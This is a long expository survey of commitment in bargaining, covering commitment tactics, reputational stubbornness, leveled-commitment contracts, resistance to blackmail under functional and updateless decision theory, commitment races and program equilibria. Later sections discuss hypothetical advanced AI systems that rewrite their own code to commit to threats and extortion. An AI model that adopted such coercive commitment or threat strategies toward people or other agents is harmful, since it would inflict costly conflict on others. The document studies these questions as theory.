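Each side does better by attempting commitment, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When both try, they waste a quarter of the pie on average, because both commitments hold a quarter of the time. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability q, the average loss is q² of the pie. This is 1% if attempts succeed a tenth of the time and 81% if they succeed nine times out of ten. More reliable commitments therefore help a side if only that side uses them, but hurt both sides if both do.

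### What a small cost changes

The example assumes that a side that commits will demand everything. Whether more moderate commitments can be stable depends on whether attempting one costs anything. Suppose attempts are free and succeed 90% of the time. Both sides could then commit to half the pie and get 0.5 each. A side that demanded everything instead would expect only 0.14, because its commitment would usually conflict with the other side's.

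Now suppose each attempt to commit reduces the payoff of the side making it by 0.01. If both sides are committing to half, either can stay flexible instead, still get half and save the 0.01. But once one side is flexible, the other does better to demand everything, so even this small deduction makes the equal split unstable. Both sides end up trying to commit to taking everything, and each expects only 0.085 after the deduction.

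Committing to a share between half and everything doesn't help either. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, gives the reasoning for commitments that always hold. If the two sides would otherwise split the pie equally, neither has reason to commit to half or less, since staying flexible does at least as well. Any opponent who does commit must therefore be demanding more than half, so a side that commits to 80% will clash with that opponent. It would do better to commit to demanding everything with probability 80% and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible opponent, it would then get 0.9 of the pie on average, before the cost of committing, instead of 0.8. It would also clash less often with a committed opponent. The same reasoning applies if attempts to commit sometimes fail.

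A high enough cost deters attempts to commit. If the opponent is also attempting to commit, an attempt raises a side's average payoff by q(1 − q)/2, so it is not worthwhile if it costs more than that. This limit is 0.125 when q is 0.5 and 0.045 when q is 0.9.

When q is 1, commitments never fail, the limit falls to zero and the game becomes a version of Chicken. A side that expects the other to commit would gain nothing by committing too, and would lose the cost of the attempt, c. In two equilibria, one side commits and takes everything. In a third, each side commits with probability 1 − 2c. If c is 0.01, each commits 98% of the time, they clash about 96% of the time, and each expects to get just 0.01. In *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that when commitments are irrevocable and c is this small, the only alternative to costly conflict is for one side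 to have clear authority over the other.

These results depend on a commitment being equally likely to hold whatever the two sides demand. Dutta (2011) drops this assumption. The cost of backing down can now be anything from zero to more than the pie is worth, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. The more one side demands, the less the other would get by conceding, so the more likely the other is to hold out. This often gives both sides enough reason to moderate their demands. For example, if they face the same unknown cost, the side that asked for clearly less gets its way whenever either side gives in. Each therefore wants to ask for less than the other, and they always reach agreement. If their costs are independent, they also always reach agreement as long as high costs are likely enough.

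Dutta's example is a dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. When they made their demands, neither could be sure whose side the public would take. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed everyone that Hazare would disappoint a huge following if he backed down, while the government had less to lose by doing so, and the government gave way.

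### Backing down at a price

Backing down from a demand often costs more the further a side retreats. Muthoo (1996), in *A Bargaining Model Based on the Commitment Tactic*, assumed that both sides know these costs in advance. If their demands conflict, they settle according to the Nash bargaining solution, taking these costs into account. Both sides foresee this, so they make compatible demands from the start and waste nothing. A side with a higher cost of backing down gets a larger share.

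Suppose each side's payoff is its share of the pie, minus a penalty for backing down. The penalty is 3 per unit conceded for side 1 and 1 per unit for side 2. If side 1 gave up a tenth of the pie, it would incur a penalty of 0.3 in addition to the lost share. In Muthoo's model, the two sides divide the pie in the ratio 1 + 3 to 1 + 1, so side 1 gets two thirds.

In Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), two sides whose demands conflict don't settle by Nash's rule. Instead, each chooses once whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer, and if both stick, they get nothing. With the same costs as before, side 1 can get anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pie.

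Side 1 cannot get 90%, because side 2 could respond to such a large demand by asking for 0.3 instead of 0.1. If side 2 then backed down, it would get 0.1 but lose 0.2 for backing down, so it would rather have no deal. If side 1 backed down, it would get 0.7 and lose 0.6, which is still better than no deal. Side 1 would therefore back down.

As the penalties for backing down grow, the range narrows. If both penalties are ten times as high, side 1 gets between about 73% and 76%. In the limit it gets 75%, so the two payoffs have the same 3-to-1 ratio as the penalties. This is an example of the Kalai solution, which divides the gains from a deal in a fixed proportion.

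Dutta later extended the model to many rounds of bargaining in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023). If neither side concedes, both make new demands in the next round. When backing down is very costly, they again agree on the Kalai solution, provided that they never follow a plan that both would prefer to renegotiate. The proportion now depends on their patience as well as their costs of backing down. If they can follow plans that both would prefer to renegotiate, they may start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

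The choice between the Nash and Kalai solutions matters when the two sides value the pie differently. Suppose the whole pie is worth 2 to side 1 and 1 to side 2, and backing down costs each side the same amount. The Nash solution gives each side half the pie, because doubling one side's payoffs doesn't change how it divides the pie. The Kalai solution equalizes their payoffs, so side 1 gets only a third. Side 1 has more to lose if they fail to agree, so the same cost does less to keep it from backing down.

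Even commitments that almost always fail can affect a deal. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of Greece's 2015 talks with its creditors. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras insisted his government would not back down on pensions or labor issues. In July, he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of his "red lines" in return for an €86 billion rescue package. Most observers had expected Greece to give way, which raises the question of why he drew the lines at all.

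Tatur argues that an opening position can influence the eventual compromise. In the model, a buyer and a seller each name a price and try to commit to it. Each attempt succeeds with a small probability, and a side whose attempt fails can either insist on its price or compromise. If both compromise, they settle on the price halfway between their offers.

Suppose the price must be between 0 and 1, both sides care only about the price, and each attempt to commit holds 5% of the time. The seller then asks for 0.525 and the buyer offers 0.475. They usually agree on 0.5 and fail to agree only when both attempts hold, which happens once in 400 negotiations. As commitments become weaker, the two prices converge on the Nash bargaining solution, but the relative strength of the commitments still matters. If the seller's attempts hold 2% of the time and the buyer's 1%, the seller gets about two thirds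 of the gains.

In Tatur's model, the sides make moderate demands because a failed commitment still influences the compromise. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, by contrast, the sides fall back on a fixed split if both attempts fail, so neither gains by demanding less. In Tatur's, a seller who asks for too much makes the compromise worse for the buyer, who is then more likely to insist on the lower price. For the same reason, a buyer's skill at haggling can backfire. If the buyer can pull the compromise toward their own price, the seller can ask for more without making the buyer unwilling to compromise, and the final price ends up higher.

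### How long a commitment lasts

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies commitments that expire after each round. The two sides take turns making proposals. At the start of every round, each can commit, at a small cost, to rejecting anything below a certain share.

The proposer has no reason to pay for a commitment, because she can propose the share she wants. The responder does, so he commits to the largest share that she would rather give him than wait for the next round, and she offers it immediately. This reverses the usual advantage of going first. If the pie shrinks by a tenth each round and there are many rounds, the proposer gets about 0.47 of the pie instead of 0.53. The result depends on commitments expiring quickly and on both sides knowing whose turn it is to propose. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) have since studied such commitments experimentally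 in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*.

If commitments can last for many rounds, agreement may take longer. In *Tough negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen let commitments lapse at random and allowed a side to commit again after its commitment lapsed. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give way first.

Delay is also a danger when many parties have to agree. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, studied groups of three or more whose members can each try to commit to a minimum share at the start of every round. An attempt may fail because the member finds a "loophole". For example, a country might base its position in climate talks on emissions per person, then lose the argument when new data show its emissions are higher than it thought. If everyone must agree, there is always an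 equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. If the group can go ahead without one member, the delay disappears, because a member that holds out for too much risks being left out and members therefore compete to be included.

A deal can also set a precedent for later negotiations. In Pei's model, two sides divide a new pie in every period. If both stay flexible, they divide it as they did the last time they reached an agreement. If one commits and the other is flexible, the committed side gets what it demands, and that division becomes the new status quo. Commitments always hold, so if both sides commit to incompatible demands, that period's pie is destroyed.

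This gives each side a reason to try to take everything, since one success can benefit it for years, but also a reason to protect a fair precedent. If both sides are patient, prefer an even split to a gamble and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which they commit to demanding half in almost every period. A side could avoid that small loss by staying flexible, but it would then risk losing both the current pie and the precedent. This risk exists only if each side occasionally demands everything. The probability of such a demand approaches zero as the sides become more patient and the loss from committing shrinks.

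The result depends on today's division becoming tomorrow's status quo. If something outside the sides' control determines the status quo, they go back to committing only to the whole pie. Even with precedents, Pei shows only that fair equilibria exist. In other equilibria, the sides waste much of the pie.

### A small chance of being stubborn

In reputational bargaining, a side doesn't need a device to bind itself. There is a small chance that it is stubborn and will never accept less than its demand, and only that side knows whether it is. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes how ordinary negotiators can exploit this uncertainty by imitating stubborn ones. The longer an ordinary negotiator holds out, the more convincing the imitation becomes.

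Suppose two sides each demand 0.6 of a pie, and each month of delay reduces what each side would get by a tenth. Giving in yields 0.4, so a side that waits a month before giving in loses 0.04. If the other side gives in first, the side that waited gets an extra 0.2. An ordinary side is willing to wait only if the other has at least about a one-in-five chance of giving in each month (0.04/0.2). As long as neither gives in, each becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn.

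A side with a 1% chance of being stubborn would have to hold out for about 23 months to convince the other completely that it is. With a 0.1% chance, it would take about 35 months. An ordinary side has no reason to keep waiting once it is certain that the other will never give in, so the side with the weaker reputation has to make up the difference at the start by giving in immediately 90% of the time. If it holds out instead, its chance of being stubborn rises to 1%, the same as the other side's. A side that almost certainly isn't stubborn can therefore win immediately 90% of the time because the other is even less likely to be stubborn.

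If both sides have a 1% chance of being stubborn, neither gives in immediately. An ordinary negotiator then expects only 0.4 of the pie, and the two sides together lose a fifth of its value.

Asking for less can strengthen a side's position in this model, as it does in Dutta's. Suppose side 2 lowers its demand to 0.5 while side 1 still asks for 0.6. Side 1 can now get 0.5 by giving in, so it will wait only if side 2 gives in more often than before. Each month that side 2 holds out is then stronger evidence that it is stubborn, so its reputation for stubbornness grows faster than side 1's. Side 1 has to give in immediately about 60% of the time, which raises side 2's expected payoff from 0.4 to about 0.46. If each side's chance of being stubborn were one in a million, side 1 would give in immediately about 94% of the time.

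This power depends on both sides lacking a better alternative to giving in. Miettinen and Perea cite Compte and Jehiel, who showed in 2002 that outside options can remove the effect of a reputation for stubbornness. Someone who can get a better deal elsewhere doesn't have to give in to an opponent who seems stubborn, so the opponent gains less by seeming stubborn.

The chance that a side is stubborn also affects the deal differently from the chance that its commitment will hold. Tatur compares the two using a reputational model by Kambe (1999), in which each side chooses a demand and may then become stubborn about it. If both sides are very unlikely to become stubborn, the deal is the same even when one is three times as likely as the other to do so. In Tatur's own model, a side whose commitments are three times as likely to hold gets about three quarters of the gains. The results differ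 because reputations build up over a long contest in Kambe's model, whereas the sides in Tatur's model decide only once whether to insist.

### Contracts with a paid exit

Sometimes both sides benefit if they can withdraw from a commitment. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) designed contracts for software agents that negotiate on behalf of different owners. A leveled commitment contract specifies a price for a task and a penalty for each side, and either side can cancel by paying its penalty to the other.

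In their main example, a contractor needs someone to do a task. If it waits, it could hire someone else at a price anywhere from 0 to 100, or 50 on average. The agent that might do the task could find other work that pays anywhere from 0 to 110, or 55 on average. A fully binding contract is impossible, because the contractor won't pay more than 50 and the agent won't accept less than 55.

Sandholm and Lesser set the price at 52.5, with a penalty of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the agent. The agent must decide first whether to cancel, and neither side knows what the other has found elsewhere. The contractor cancels if it finds a price below 22.5, since it then saves more than the penalty, and this happens 22.5% of the time. The contractor's average cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, while the agent's average income rises from 55 to about 61.7. Both gain because each can take an unusually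 good offer and compensate the other.

However, the two sides can remain in a contract even when one could leave, pay the penalty and still be better off. If the agent only compared its options, it would leave for any offer above 72.5, which would cover the contract price and the penalty. Instead it waits for an offer above 87, because if it stays, the contractor might still cancel and pay it 30. Sandholm and Lesser prove that suitable penalties can nevertheless raise both sides' expected payoffs above what any given binding contract gives them, as long as there is some chance that one side will find a good enough offer elsewhere.

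A contract could instead list what each side must do in every possible future, but the list can become too long to write, and a side might lie about events that only it can observe. A penalty avoids both problems because each side can decide for itself whether leaving is worth the penalty. This helps only if the sides may learn something new after they sign, because otherwise they would have no reason to pay to leave.

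Schelling's house buyer can also break his commitment by paying a penalty, but the penalty is $5,000, so large that he would never pay it. With a $1,000 penalty, he would still be willing to pay up to $19,000 for the house, and the seller could hold out for nearly that much. A penalty that backs a threat or a final offer therefore has to be high enough that the other side never expects anyone to pay it, whereas leveled commitment contracts need penalties that are sometimes worth paying.

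## Theory: threats against agents whose response is predicted

Schelling's house buyer needs a bet to hold firm at $16,000, because otherwise the seller expects him to give way. The target of a threat may not need such a device if others can predict its response, because a threatener that foresees a refusal has little reason to make the threat.

### Why a predictable refusal can prevent a threat

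Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She can predict the target perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees that the target will pay.

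The blackmailer would lose far more by publishing than she could gain from blackmail, so she makes the threat only if she expects the target to pay. She always predicts the target's response correctly, and therefore blackmails only targets that would pay. Those targets lose $1,000, while targets that would refuse lose nothing.

Even if her predictions were imperfect, the threatener should run the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid, because she gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if it refuses.

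### Choosing a policy instead of an act

A target that receives the letter seems to have every reason to pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends paying, and so does evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. The blackmailer can work this out, so she knows she can safely blackmail anyone who follows either theory. Before the letter arrived, the same target would have paid for a way to commit itself to refusing.

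In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) trace the problem to choosing one act at a time. In their example, a researcher has the source code of an AI agent that trades on the stock market and can use it to predict the agent perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market, costing both of them at least $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay.

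An agent that waits to see the virus and then picks the best act will pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that it should instead choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to everything it might observe. The researcher releases the virus only if the agent's policy is to pay, so the agent loses $100 million with that policy and nothing with a policy of refusing. It therefore adopts the policy of refusing and follows it even if it sees the virus. Decision theories of this kind are called updateless because the agent chooses its policy before considering what it has observed.

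Choosing policies isn't always enough. Suppose the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from an earlier copy of its original code, and the agent can now rewrite itself so that it will never pay. An agent that reasons causally treats the copy's choice as fixed and independent of its own. If it expects the copy to leave itself unchanged and pay, it also expects the researcher to release the virus, whatever the agent does now. Rewriting itself would then only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it might pay millions to avoid the change.

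To escape this, the agent has to recognize that the copy runs the same procedure and will reach the same conclusion. If the agent decides to rewrite itself, the copy does too, and the researcher foresees a refusal. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines this idea with the choice of policies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly describes functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, as updatelessness plus a different notion of causality.

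In Mechanical Blackmail, a target that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, even after it has received the letter. It reasons that if its decision procedure leads to payment, the blackmailer will foresee this and run the program, and the target will lose $1,000. If the procedure leads to refusal, she will almost certainly never run the program.

It would still refuse if the blackmailer wrongly expected payment from 0.09% of the targets that would refuse, because refusing would then cost $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, and above that the target should pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of a rate at which it pays, which looks like a misprint for 0.11%.) In general, refusal is the better policy if the chance that a refuser will be harmed is less than the demand divided by the harm. This is the same fraction as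 Ellsberg's critical risk, but the chance of harm now also depends on how likely the threatener is to make the threat.

For the stock-trading agent, the fraction is two thirds, so refusing makes sense even if the researcher is a poor predictor. Refusal is hardest to justify when a small demand is backed by a threat of very large harm.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes being predictable in this way as a free commitment. The agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, without paying for a commitment device or needing a chance to use one beforehand. How well this works depends on how accurately the other side predicts. In Topper's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver judges correctly only 70% of the time whether the hitchhiker will pay, yet a hitchhiker who would pay loses $300,700 on average, compared with $700,000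 for one who would not.

Thinking about policies also helps against demands that involve no threat. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict whether the agent will pay. He sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. An evidential reasoner pays because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one. It loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that never pays.

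### After the threat has arrived

The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds this advice absurd. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing like this will ever happen to them again. Schwarz thinks they should obviously pay. People who refuse may be less likely to face blackmail, but this person is already facing it, and refusing now can't change that.

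Schwarz assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. With a less careful blackmailer, both sides would advise paying. When the blackmailer is careful enough, the two sides disagree, and Schwarz concedes that neither can settle the dispute from premises that both accept.

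Part of the disagreement is about how to measure success. People who pay do better among those who have already received the letter, but people who refuse may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer letters. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should care about the lifetime total, but points out that the best design depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish agents that follow functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their theory is meant for "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what an agent does and not on which theory it follows, although they have no precise definition of fairness.

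Schwarz also suggests making an agent resist blackmail by changing what it wants. A proud or vengeful person might prefer to see the blackmailer ruined too, even if they suffer greatly themselves. Refusing is then the best act by ordinary causal reasoning, and a blackmailer who knows this will stay away. This avoids the strange reasoning, but if someone mistakenly threatens a vengeful target anyway, the target will still refuse and suffer the consequences.

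The gap that Yudkowsky and Soares admit in their theory also matters here. Schwarz asks what else would change if a decision procedure gave a different output. If the procedure refused this blackmailer, would it also refuse a slightly different one, or a shopkeeper who insists on a high price? Without an answer, it is unclear which other decisions the agent should consider.

A threatener only needs to know which theory the target follows, not which theory is correct. If the target agrees with Schwarz, it will pay once the letter arrives, so a threatener that predicts well will send the letter.

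### Threateners that refusal does not deter

The case for refusing depends on the threatener using a prediction of the target's response to decide whether to make the threat. A criminal might instead send the same ransom demand to a million addresses without finding out anything about the people behind them. Refusing then doesn't make a threat any less likely, so if he will harm those who refuse, a target that chooses the best policy should pay whenever the demand is smaller than the harm.

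A few such threateners can be enough to change the best policy from refusing to paying. Suppose that one blackmailer in 500 runs the program in Mechanical Blackmail without making a prediction, and the rest predict perfectly. A target that refuses then loses $2,000 on average for each blackmailer it meets, while a target that pays loses $1,000.

Even an agent that refuses threats gets out of the way of a falling boulder, because the boulder doesn't respond to anyone's policy. A threatener might therefore try to make itself equally unresponsive, for example by sending a messenger with no authority to negotiate. Defenders of refusal reply that if someone made the other side unresponsive because they expected targets to give way, the target should treat it as a threat and refuse. That seems right in principle, but the target has to work out why the other side is unresponsive, and the threatener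 has a strong incentive to hide the reason.

Refusal can also fail when a threatener faces many targets at once. *Blackmail, continued*, a short online essay, uses the example of American prosecutors who threaten defendants with a long list of charges to get them to plead guilty to a lesser one. If a defendant refuses, the prosecutor can seek a severe sentence as a warning to others, so punishment is useful even against someone who would never have given in.

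For example, suppose a threatener faces 1,000 people, of whom ten will always refuse to pay. The others will each pay $100 as long as they see refusers punished. If punishing each refuser costs $2,000, the threatener spends $20,000 on punishment and collects $99,000. It would lose money only if at least 48 people refused.

The threatener could leave the ten alone if it could identify them. But the other 990 might then decide that refusing works, unless they knew the threatener could tell them apart from the ten. The effect of one person's refusal therefore depends on what everyone else believes. *Blackmail, continued* concludes that even an ideal updateless agent must sometimes give in.

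Targets do better if they can act together. In a discussion of the essay, one reader suggests a mutual fund against blackmail, and another points out that the courts could not cope if most defendants insisted on a trial. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a case where Alice's button would destroy $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of Bob's $10,000. If the ten don't cooperate, she can threaten them one at a time. If they all retaliate whenever she threatens one of them, she has less to gain from each threat and just as much to lose. Threatening all ten at once might not work either, because each would hope the others would pay.

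### Why the threatener can use the same argument

A policy of refusing works because the threatener adjusts to it. But a threatener could also adopt a fixed policy and leave the target to adjust. The table shows the possible payoffs in the stock-trading example, in millions of dollars, with the threatener's first.

| | Target always refuses | Target does what is best given the threatener's policy |
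|---|---|---|
| **Threatener always threatens and carries it out** | −150, −150 | 100, −100 |
| **Threatener threatens only if the target will pay** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the target adjusts to the threatener's policy, the threatener does best to threaten regardless of the response it predicts. If the target always refuses, the threatener does best to threaten only those who will pay, so it leaves this target alone. As in the game of Chicken, there are two stable outcomes, and each side prefers the one in which the other gives way. If each side adopts a fixed policy hoping the other will adjust, they both lose $150 million.

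Better prediction doesn't settle which agent should give way. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's code, and finds it just as plausible that the target gives in when it sees the threatener's commitment as that the threatener gives up when it sees the target's refusal. If only one agent can predict the other, the one that can't may even have the advantage. Its opponent sees its commitments and has to take them into account, while it can't see any commitments its opponent has made.

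Factors outside the two policies might favor refusal. Threats destroy value on average, so agents that are as likely to be targets as threateners have a common interest in discouraging them. An updateless agent might go further and never threaten anyone, reasoning that agents who think like it would otherwise threaten it too. Retaliation also favors refusal. Suppose Bob has his own button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost her $2,500 instead of $500.

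These arguments are not decisive against a threatener that has little to lose or is confident that nobody will ever threaten it. The case for refusing threats is therefore stronger in a community of similar agents than in a single encounter between strangers.

### Telling threats from trade

A policy of refusing all threats also needs a way to recognize them. Suppose a seller would accept any price above $10 for an object, a buyer would pay up to $20, and neither can deal with anyone else. The seller says she won't take less than $16. If she walks away from an offer of $14, she loses $4 and the buyer loses $6, so her announcement is a threat in the strict sense. The same is true if the buyer says he won't pay more than $14. Two agents that refuse every threat would never agree on a price. In the ultimatum game, they would reject any offer backed by a refusal to offer more.

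The natural way to distinguish a threat from an ordinary offer is to compare the result of refusing with a default. A buyer whose purchase falls through is no worse off than if he had never met the seller, but a blackmail target whose information is published is much worse off than if the blackmailer had done nothing. On this view, an agent should refuse to pay to avoid harm that would leave it below the default, but remain willing to bargain over gains above it.

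But by the time someone has made a demand, the default is no longer available, and the remaining payoffs don't identify it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests defining it as what the other side would have done if it had simply pursued its own interests. This works for the blackmailer, who would have kept quiet. It works less well for a passer-by who demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child. If he is completely selfish, his default is to walk on, so his demand counts as an offer to trade. Most people would call it extortion, because they think he ought to save the child anyway.

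Defining the default by what the threatener wants also gives threateners a reason to change their preferences. An agent that came to enjoy hurting people could describe its demands as offers to give up a pleasure. The target would then have to ask why the agent came to enjoy it, much as it has to ask where a boulder came from.

A more useful test may be what behavior a payment encourages. Paying for bread gives bakers a reason to bake more, while paying blackmailers gives them a reason to look for more secrets. This test explains why an agent might accept one proposal and reject another with identical payoffs. But applying it requires predicting how others will respond to the agent's policy, and it doesn't determine how much to pay for the bread.

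### Yielding some of the time

An agent can decide what deal would be fair, then accept any worse offer with a probability just low enough that the other side would expect to do better by offering the fair deal.

Suppose the responder in the $10 ultimatum game thinks that $5 each is fair, and the proposer offers her only $4. If she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, he gets slightly less than $5 on average. He therefore gains nothing by offering less than half, but she still gets the $4 most of the time. The table shows the limit that her probability of accepting must stay slightly below for several offers.

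| Proposer's offer | Chance of accepting | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $1 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

The same rule works in Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, tossing a coin for who yields is worth 2 to each driver on average. Suppose one driver commits to holding firm instead. If the other yields 97% of the time, the driver who committed gets

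0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is less than 2. He would have done better to toss the coin.

Against an opponent who has already committed, a driver who follows this rule gets −3.97 on average, whereas she would get −1 by always yielding. Most of the loss comes from the 3% chance of a crash. Schwarz's objection therefore still applies, although she loses far less than the 100 points she would lose by never yielding.

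The rule's value depends on how many opponents it deters. If everyone would otherwise commit to holding firm against her, she gains from the rule as long as it leads about half of them to toss a coin instead. A policy of never yielding would have to lead at least 97% of them to do so. Yielding some of the time is therefore much safer than never yielding if some opponents are careless or bad at predicting.

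The rule also applies to threats that offer the target nothing. In Mechanical Blackmail, a target that pays 99.9% of the time leaves the blackmailer with an average loss of $1, which is enough to deter her. Once blackmailed, this target loses about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if it always refused. It can pay this often and still deter her because publication would cost her so much. Alice's button costs her only $500 to press, and she demands $1,000, so Bob must pay less than a third of the time to make her threat unprofitable. If she threatens him anyway and presses the button whenever he refuses, he loses more than $7,000 on average. The rule is therefore expensive for the target when a threat is cheap to carry out. It also requires that the target know the threatener's costs and that the threatener believe the target will sometimes refuse.

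Another problem arises when the two sides disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer in the ultimatum game believes that he deserves $6, perhaps because he did more of the work. He offers $4, and the responder rejects it about one time in six. Neither is trying to exploit the other, but they lose a sixth of the money on average. If he believes that he deserves $8, they lose more than a third.

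The responder could reduce this waste by adjusting her idea of fairness when her deals keep failing. But then others could exploit her by insisting on an extreme idea of fairness until she moved toward it. If she never adjusts, the waste continues as long as the disagreement does. The rule limits the damage from a disagreement about fairness, but the two sides still need another way to resolve it.

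### Commitment races

The driver who throws out his steering wheel gains only if the other driver sees it and gives way. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that the prospect of such a gain can push agents to commit too early. It describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about, as both "bullies" and "cowards". They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they are sufficiently worried about their reputation.

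When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can control what the other does. An agent can be second even if it acts earlier in time, because it might work out by reasoning alone that the other has made, or will make, a certain commitment. It then gives in to that commitment, so it would have done better to commit before thinking that far ahead. Knowledge about the other side becomes a disadvantage, and each agent has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

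Agents that commit before they know much can make incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each decide early to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Because these standards differ, the two systems are already committed to a war when they meet years later.

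The two standards can differ a good deal. Suppose side 1 can get up to 5 without reducing side 2's payoff below its maximum of 10. Beyond that, each extra unit for side 1 reduces side 2's payoff by two, until side 1 has 10 and side 2 has nothing. The Nash solution gives them 5 and 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.7 each. If side 1 insists on 6.7 and side 2 insists on 10, no agreement can satisfy both, although each is asking only for what it considers fair.

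One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they may have to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. They would all benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each can gain by committing first.

People rarely ruin each other through threats. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might be different because they could bind themselves by changing their own code, and because others might find it easier to verify their commitments and harder to retaliate. Some might also care less about their reputation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to commit that lets AI agents trust one another could also make extortion easier. Kokotajlo was not certain in 2019 that commitment races would be a serious problem, but added a note in 2020 calling them one of the most important things to think about.

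Some people believe that updatelessness removes the problem. An updateless agent doesn't have to give way when it learns that another agent has committed to holding firm. It can follow a policy of sometimes refusing to give way, even though conflict results, which makes such commitments unprofitable. It then has no reason to avoid learning about others, and they have no reason to rush to commit.

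Critics answer that this moves the race to an earlier stage. An updateless agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it starts with, so becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. If it starts out believing that most agents give way, it may choose an aggressive policy and keep to it after learning that they don't. Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs could then both refuse to give way, with results as bad as when two drivers in a game of chicken both throw out their steering wheels.

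Much of the debate since 2024 has been about whether an agent can avoid this trade-off. If it lets new information change its policy, others can exploit it by committing first, but if it doesn't, it may be stuck with a policy it chose in ignorance. As a compromise, an agent could ignore its observations when choosing a policy but still learn from its own reasoning. It would then have less reason to avoid thinking, but a rival could regain the advantage by making a commitment the agent can discover through reasoning.

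Another suggestion is that an agent put off the dangerous step of considering what any particular rival might do until it has studied bargaining in general and decided how to handle disagreements about fairness. It could also adopt a firm rule against letting others profit from threatening it. If enough agents had such rules, committing early to an aggressive demand would mostly lead to damaging fights, so agents would have an incentive to wait rather than race to commit first.

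A rule like this prevents exploitation but not necessarily harm. An aggressive agent may have committed to a threat because it expected most others to give in, and it will then carry out the threat against those who don't. The rule therefore protects an agent from harm only if potential threateners take account of it before they commit.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. Those arguments often assume that capable agents will find a way to coordinate because they would all benefit from it. But each agent would also benefit from coordinating on its own preferred terms, which is why they race.

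## Theory: commitments conditional on the other side's decision procedure

A driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel commits to one action, whatever the other driver has done. Under a conditional commitment, the action depends on what the other side has committed to, as when a country promises to disarm if its neighbor makes the same promise. Software is well suited to such commitments because one program can read another's code before acting.

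### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each side hands in a computer program instead of choosing an action. The programs receive each other's code and then choose the actions. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither side could do better by handing in a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces its best-known program back to the 1980s:

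*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Suppose two strangers both submit this program in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where mutual cooperation pays each side $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays $1,000. The texts match, so both programs cooperate. If one stranger had submitted anything else, the other's program would have defected, and the stranger who submitted something different would have received at most $1,000. The strangers make their choices depend on each other by submitting this program, whereas the psychological twins in the original story made the same choice because they happened to reason alike.

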